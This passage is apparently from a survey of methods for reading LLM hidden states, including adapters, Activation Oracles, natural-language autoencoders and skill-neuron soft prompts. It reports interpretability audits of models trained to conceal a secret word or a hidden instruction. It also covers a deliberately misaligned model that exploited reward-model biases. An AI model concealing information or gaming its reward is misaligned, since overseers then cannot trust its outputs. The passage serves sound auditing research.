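An adapter's vector b is closely analogous to a readout prompt, since b is one trained vector at the input and a readout prompt is ten. But the adapter adds b to the hidden state h at a single position, while a readout prompt stays separate from the state and is combined with it through attention. The adapter therefore doesn't require choosing a transplant layer. It also has a simple no-state control, since setting h to zero shows what b produces alone.

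One adapter can serve every layer. Pepper and colleagues trained a separate α-and-b adapter for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and one shared adapter on the states' feature directions from all 32 layers. The shared adapter scored 65.7% and the separate ones 64.7%, even though the shared adapter received no layer number. In the Qwen-2.5 family, full-matrix adapters also worked across the middle half of the layers.

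This makes a shared readout prompt look more promising, but doesn't establish that one would work. Every layer of the model processes a vector that passes through an adapter, whereas the number of layers available to a readout prompt depends on which layer the state came from. A shared prompt would have to work despite that difference and the different formats of the states.

Running the state through the whole model also makes the skip-ahead problem worse. Pepper and colleagues tested whether adapters could find an unstated intermediate step, such as "Plato" in a question about the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*. The trained adapter found it for 91.0% of 500 questions, compared with 56.4% without a map. Each question had 6,400 descriptions, ten for each combination of 32 layers and 20 positions, and a single match counted as success. On questions where both methods succeeded,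 only 4.26% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the name. Even if the state at "Republic" identified only the book, the model's 32 layers could supply the author.

Training an adapter for a model with 7 to 14 billion parameters took four to six hours on one A100 GPU. For a 70B model, the paper's discussion gives about 10 GPU-hours, but its table of running times gives 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs, or 27 to 45 GPU-hours. The descriptions of Wikipedia topics, which readout prompts don't need, cost about $300 to generate.

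### LatentQA and Activation Oracles

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a decoder to answer free-text questions about hidden states. As Barez and colleagues explain, a proprietary language model first writes a control prompt, which gives the target model some property such as a persona, and a question and answer about that property. The experimenter then runs the target model on the control prompt, collects its hidden states, and fine-tunes a copy of the model as the decoder to answer the question from those states.

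For example, a system prompt may tell an assistant to be formal. The decoder receives states from the conversation and the question "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to answer "Formal and professional". This training method is called Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Li and colleagues tested it in their study of privileged information, where the decoder received all the states of one layer. Barez and colleagues list how well such a decoder generalizes as an open problem.

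Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, addressed this problem by training on more varied tasks. Their decoders, the Activation Oracles, learned from about a million examples of three kinds: the LatentQA questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and text prediction. In the text prediction task, the decoder receives states from one to 20 consecutive tokens and writes up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This is close to what a readout prompt does, except that the answer spans more tokens and the decoder's weights are trained.

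An oracle's input names the source layer, then has one placeholder for each state, then the question. After the second layer of the oracle, the experimenter adds each state to the one already at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the source state, h is the state at the placeholder, and double bars denote a vector's length. The formula scales every source state to the length of h, so states from different layers enter at the same strength. LatentQA replaces h instead, but in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments this made the states grow too large during training.

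One oracle can read several layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the target model's depth (layers 20, 40 and 60 in an 80-layer model) and used the 50% layer for their evaluations. Training with LoRA took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B, on faster GPUs than those used for the adapters.

The main tests were audits of models that concealed information. In one, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, where models followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best such method. The oracles were best or tied for best on three of four tasks. The researchers note in a summary for Anthropic that prompting the model directly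 worked better on the hidden-instruction task.

These results seem at odds with Li and colleagues' experiments on invented people, in which LIT recovered none of the made-up facts. More varied training may explain some of the difference. The targets also differ, since a secret word such as "moon" is already in the oracle's vocabulary and a made-up attribute is not. Neither decoder was trained on states from the fine-tuned model it read, so the audits show that a decoder can transfer to such a model when the answer is within its vocabulary.

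Pepper and colleagues trained small LoRA oracles on their own data and got results close to those of the adapters. The oracles scored 81.6% on topics and 62.3% on SAE features, while the adapters scored 82.9% and 59.2%. Changing the model's weights therefore brings little benefit for a single fixed question, but an oracle lets the user choose the question.

A drawback of that choice is that an oracle might draw a conclusion the model hasn't drawn and report it as the model's belief. Anthropic's summary gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. Results can also depend on how a question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained similar decoders with a simpler recipe and found that rephrasing a question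 could shift scores by 10% in either direction.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes a hidden state in enough detail for a second model to rebuild it, rather than answering a question about it. Its two trained parts both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives the state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the first l layers, reads the description and estimates the state. Training reduces the squared distance between the original state and the estimate. The reconstructor learns by regression, but gradients cannot pass back through sampled text, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning with the same distance as its penalty.

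The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean state)

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always gives the mean state and 1 for a perfect one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and then reached 0.6 to 0.8 with the joint training.

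Each autoencoder reads one layer. In the main evaluations, the autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. For an audit of a deliberately misaligned Haiku 3.5, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead chose a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Descriptions from the earlier layer mentioned these biases as a known phenomenon. Those from the two-thirds layer mentioned individual biases but not the concept that connected them, so a user who had trained only that autoencoder would have had a plausible but incomplete account.

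With the earlier layer, an automated auditor could find the root cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not reliably succeed with earlier tools under the same conditions.

Autoencoders can also reveal later tokens without a fixed lookahead distance. When Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description of its state at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference to the original state. The model then stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked cleanly only about half the time. A readout prompt would score each position in the line, which the description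 does not do.

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, one description included a source that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as FVE rose, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that individual claims are true. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more often right.

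The other obstacle is compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, for one layer. Each reading takes about 500 generated tokens, compared with four in Pal and colleagues' display.

### Neurons at a prompt's positions

*Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* uses a soft prompt to find which neurons become active with a particular skill. A neuron here is one unit in the middle of a layer's MLP. The method trains a single 20-vector prompt on a task, with no transplant, and places it after the input text. One forward pass then gives the activation of every neuron in every layer at each of the 20 positions, so one training run covers all the layers.

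The experimenter next assigns each text a number, such as 1 if the question requires spatial reasoning and 0 if it requires a metaphor. For each neuron and prompt position, the method calculates the correlation between activation and this number over a validation set. It then takes each neuron's highest correlation across positions and ranks the neurons by the absolute value of that correlation. This formula can miss a neuron with a strong negative correlation at one position, so it is safer to take absolute values before choosing the highest.

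The experiments used a Qwen 1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters. On HANS, a dataset that tests whether models judge sentences by superficial word overlap, the ten best neurons had correlations of at least 0.43 with the type of shortcut (a correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variance). On arithmetic questions, the researchers used the model's loss on each question instead of a label. The ten questions with the lowest activation of the selected neuron were all multiplications where the last digit alone was enough to pick the answer, a shortcut the researchers were not looking for.

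The method shows where activity correlates with a skill, not what a particular state contains, and the paper leaves the causal role of the neurons to later work. Selecting the best of many neurons and positions inflates the correlations, so they need to be confirmed on new texts. The method also doesn't carry over directly to readout prompts, whose vectors can't attend to the source state.

### Which reader to try first

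The readout prompt is the natural choice for studying a particular later token, because one can score its output against the model's at each lookahead. For most other purposes, another method takes less compute or is more expressive.

| Purpose | Reader to try first | Layers | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the next-token prediction | Tuned lens, or the token-identity prompt if training is impractical | One lens for each layer; the same written prompt for all | The written prompt is weak in early layers |
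| Read later tokens | Readout prompt | One prompt for each layer, or one at the best layer | Needs a no-state control |
| Ask free-text questions | Activation Oracle, or an adapter if the model must stay frozen and one question is enough | One reader for several layers | The reader may infer the answer itself |
| Explore without a question | Natural-language autoencoder | One for each layer | False details and high cost |
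| Work on a small budget | Token-identity or attribute prompt; a small adapter if labelled vectors exist | The same prompt or adapter for all | Search over layers can produce accidental successes |
| Cover every layer of a large model | OmniLens for predictions, a shared adapter for descriptions | One lens for each layer; one adapter for all | A shared adapter needs testing at several depths |
| Find neurons related to a skill | Skill-neuron method | One training run for all | Correlation only |
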